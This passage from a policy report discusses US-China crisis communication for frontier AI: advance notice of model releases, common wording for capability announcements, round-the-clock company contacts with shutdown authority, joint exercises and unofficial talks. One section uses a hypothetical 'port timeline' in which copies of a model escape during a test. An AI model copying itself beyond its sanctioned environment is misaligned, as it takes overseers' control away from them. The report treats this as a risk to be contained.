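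That division seems workable if officials enforce it. Company staff would answer technical questions, while officials would check the answers, decide what to pass on and state the government's position. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes adding scientists and independent safety groups to a joint working group, and some of them could challenge a company's account. The report cites a Reuters story that Washington had suggested that American and Chinese AI laboratories "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center considers this insufficient, and in a crisis it would also leave Beijing relying on a company's word without government backing.

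#### Advance notice of releases

The Cairo Review recommends that governments agree to give notice before the release of models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. Such notices could follow the 1988 Soviet-American agreement on missile launches, which requires a date and a place but no details of the missile's design. The Federation of American Scientists notes that China and Russia have a similar arrangement, and has published a proposal for one between China and the United States. Launch notices can continue even when relations are very bad. Shoker and colleagues report that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches after it invaded Ukraine.

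An AI notice could give the planned release date, the kind of dangerous ability involved, who will have access, whether the weights will be public, and whom to call with questions. The company would send it to its own government, which would pass it to the rival without asking for permission. This would go beyond the system Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026, which concerned incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

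The comparison with missiles is imperfect because a test launch is over within an hour, while a released model stays in use. Accidents also can't be announced in advance. Advance notice of Claude Mythos would have spared Beijing a surprise, but it would not have removed the fear that Americans could use the model to search Chinese systems for flaws.

A short standard notice carries little risk of revealing secrets, especially if the company is about to publish most of the contents anyway. The release date is commercially sensitive, and an official could leak it to a competitor, but a day's notice would leave the competitor little time to use it. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) take the danger of revealing secrets seriously, along with the risks that cooperation will strengthen a rival's AI or give it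 an opening to do harm. But they judge verification methods and shared protocols to be among the more suitable areas for joint research.

A release notice gives a rival limited reason for sabotage, because a rival gains most by stopping a model before it exists and the notice arrives after the company has finished training. Belfield's partners would notify one another of training runs. Sharing that notice with a rival would be much riskier, because the rival could still try to stop the training.

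Pressure to delay is harder to avoid. Beijing could protest when it receives a notice, and a president in the middle of trade talks might press the company to wait. Limiting the notice to 24 hours, as with missiles, leaves less time for such pressure. It also leaves defenders almost no time to repair their software, which can take weeks, so companies would still need to report serious flaws separately and earlier.

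Under a system of notices, a missing notice would also be evidence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 1% chance that Washington is secretly behind an unsettling release. Honest companies forget to give notice 5% of the time, whereas a government planning a surprise would omit it 80% of the time. A missing notice should then raise Beijing's suspicion to about 14%. If a third of developers never take part, it should raise suspicion to only about 2%. Wide participation makes the system more informative but also makes a clerical error more alarming, so the rival should telephone before drawing conclusions.

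Developers of open-weight models are the most likely to stay outside a notification system. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework, so it would need Beijing to bring in companies such as Moonshot AI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* suggests reaching these models through the firms that distribute them. Cloud companies and platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign open model had passed American safety tests before hosting it. They could ask for proof of notice at the same time. A developer could still post the weights elsewhere, but most users would learn of the model later, and the largest platforms would not be spreading it in the meantime.

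#### The wording of announcements

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere belief that an adversary is months from AGI can destabilise international relations, because rivals will act on rumours. According to the Cairo Review, when American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Beijing may take this as a statement of American intent. It contrasts these executives with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who rejects the comparison and says he recommends his chips to his family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

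AI companies could agree on a common format for announcing dangerous capabilities. They would say what they had tested, who had checked the results, what defences the model had faced and where it had failed, and they would separate forecasts from findings. The US government could not easily impose such rules on speech, so the companies would have to adopt them voluntarily.

Agreed wording would make announcements more accurate, but not always more calming. In the earlier example, a company's claim should have raised a government's estimate of a breakthrough only from 20% to 27%, because companies made such claims in 60% of the cases where they had nothing. If agreed wording cut that figure to 20%, the same claim would justify an estimate of 53%. The benefit would come from companies making fewer false claims, so that a rival would face fewer false alarms and could take more comfort from silence.

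#### Contacts and exercises

Each frontier AI company could also name an engineer who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to shut its models down. A May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished continually sharing safety knowledge from formally reporting a qualifying incident, according to the agency's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). An emergency contact would serve a different purpose, because officials could call before anyone knew whether an incident qualified.

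In the port timeline, a contact list would let the American duty officer call every frontier company as soon as Beijing asked for an explanation at hour 4, to find out whether any test had gone wrong. If one company found the escaped copies within an hour and the remaining steps still took three hours, Beijing would have its explanation at hour 8, an hour sooner than under government ownership. This would require little more than the contact list and a paid night shift.

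Governments could use exercises to test whether the list works. Shoker and colleagues suggest that governments could privately test models together, in sessions resembling diplomatic war games, so each side could see how a model behaves. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises". In a parallel exercise, the governments would each rehearse the same accident with their own companies, then compare only the lessons they chose to share.

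A useful exercise would leave the players unsure what caused the crisis. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that leaders need a way to tell whether an apparent signal reflects official policy, a machine's error or someone's manipulation. Organisers could give the Chinese players the port's records and the company's players the test logs, then see how long the two groups took to reach the same explanation.

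#### Unofficial talks

Company staff can already meet Chinese experts in unofficial ("Track II") talks. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 such dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the eighth round of one dialogue, which brought former officials, academics and people from industry to Beijing for four days in October 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists and technical experts in such meetings. MacCarthy and Schonander say that earlier unofficial talks helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024.

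People who attend these talks may overestimate what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample is small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts and referrals, but the difference would make sense if failed negotiations had made the officials cautious.

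Personal contacts could also cause trouble during an accident. An American engineer who called a Chinese acquaintance might explain the problem hours before either government did, but might get it wrong. The companies and officials would need to agree beforehand on who may call whom, so that Chinese officials did not mistake an employee's guess for the US government's explanation.

### What needs the rival's consent

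The United States could adopt many of these measures without China's agreement. The table shows who would have to take part in each.

| Measure | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| A named official to delay releases and order shutdowns | The US government, probably with new legislation |
| Round-the-clock company contacts | The US government and American companies |
| Common wording for announcements | American companies |
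| Parallel exercises | Each government and its own companies |
| One-sided notice of American releases | The US government and American companies |
| An allied project | The United States, its allies and the companies |
| Reciprocal notices and joint exercises | Both governments |
| A standing dialogue with industry subgroups | Both governments |
| Unofficial talks | The participants, and in practice Beijing's tolerance |

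Washington could begin sending Beijing short notices of major releases without requiring the same in return, and see whether Beijing reciprocated. The United States has given a rival one-sided help before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer. Washington would give up little if the notices contained only what the companies were about to announce.

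The measures that need Beijing's consent depend heavily on the domestic ones. A Chinese official could answer the new channel immediately and still learn nothing if the American on the other end could not reach the engineer who knew what the model was doing.
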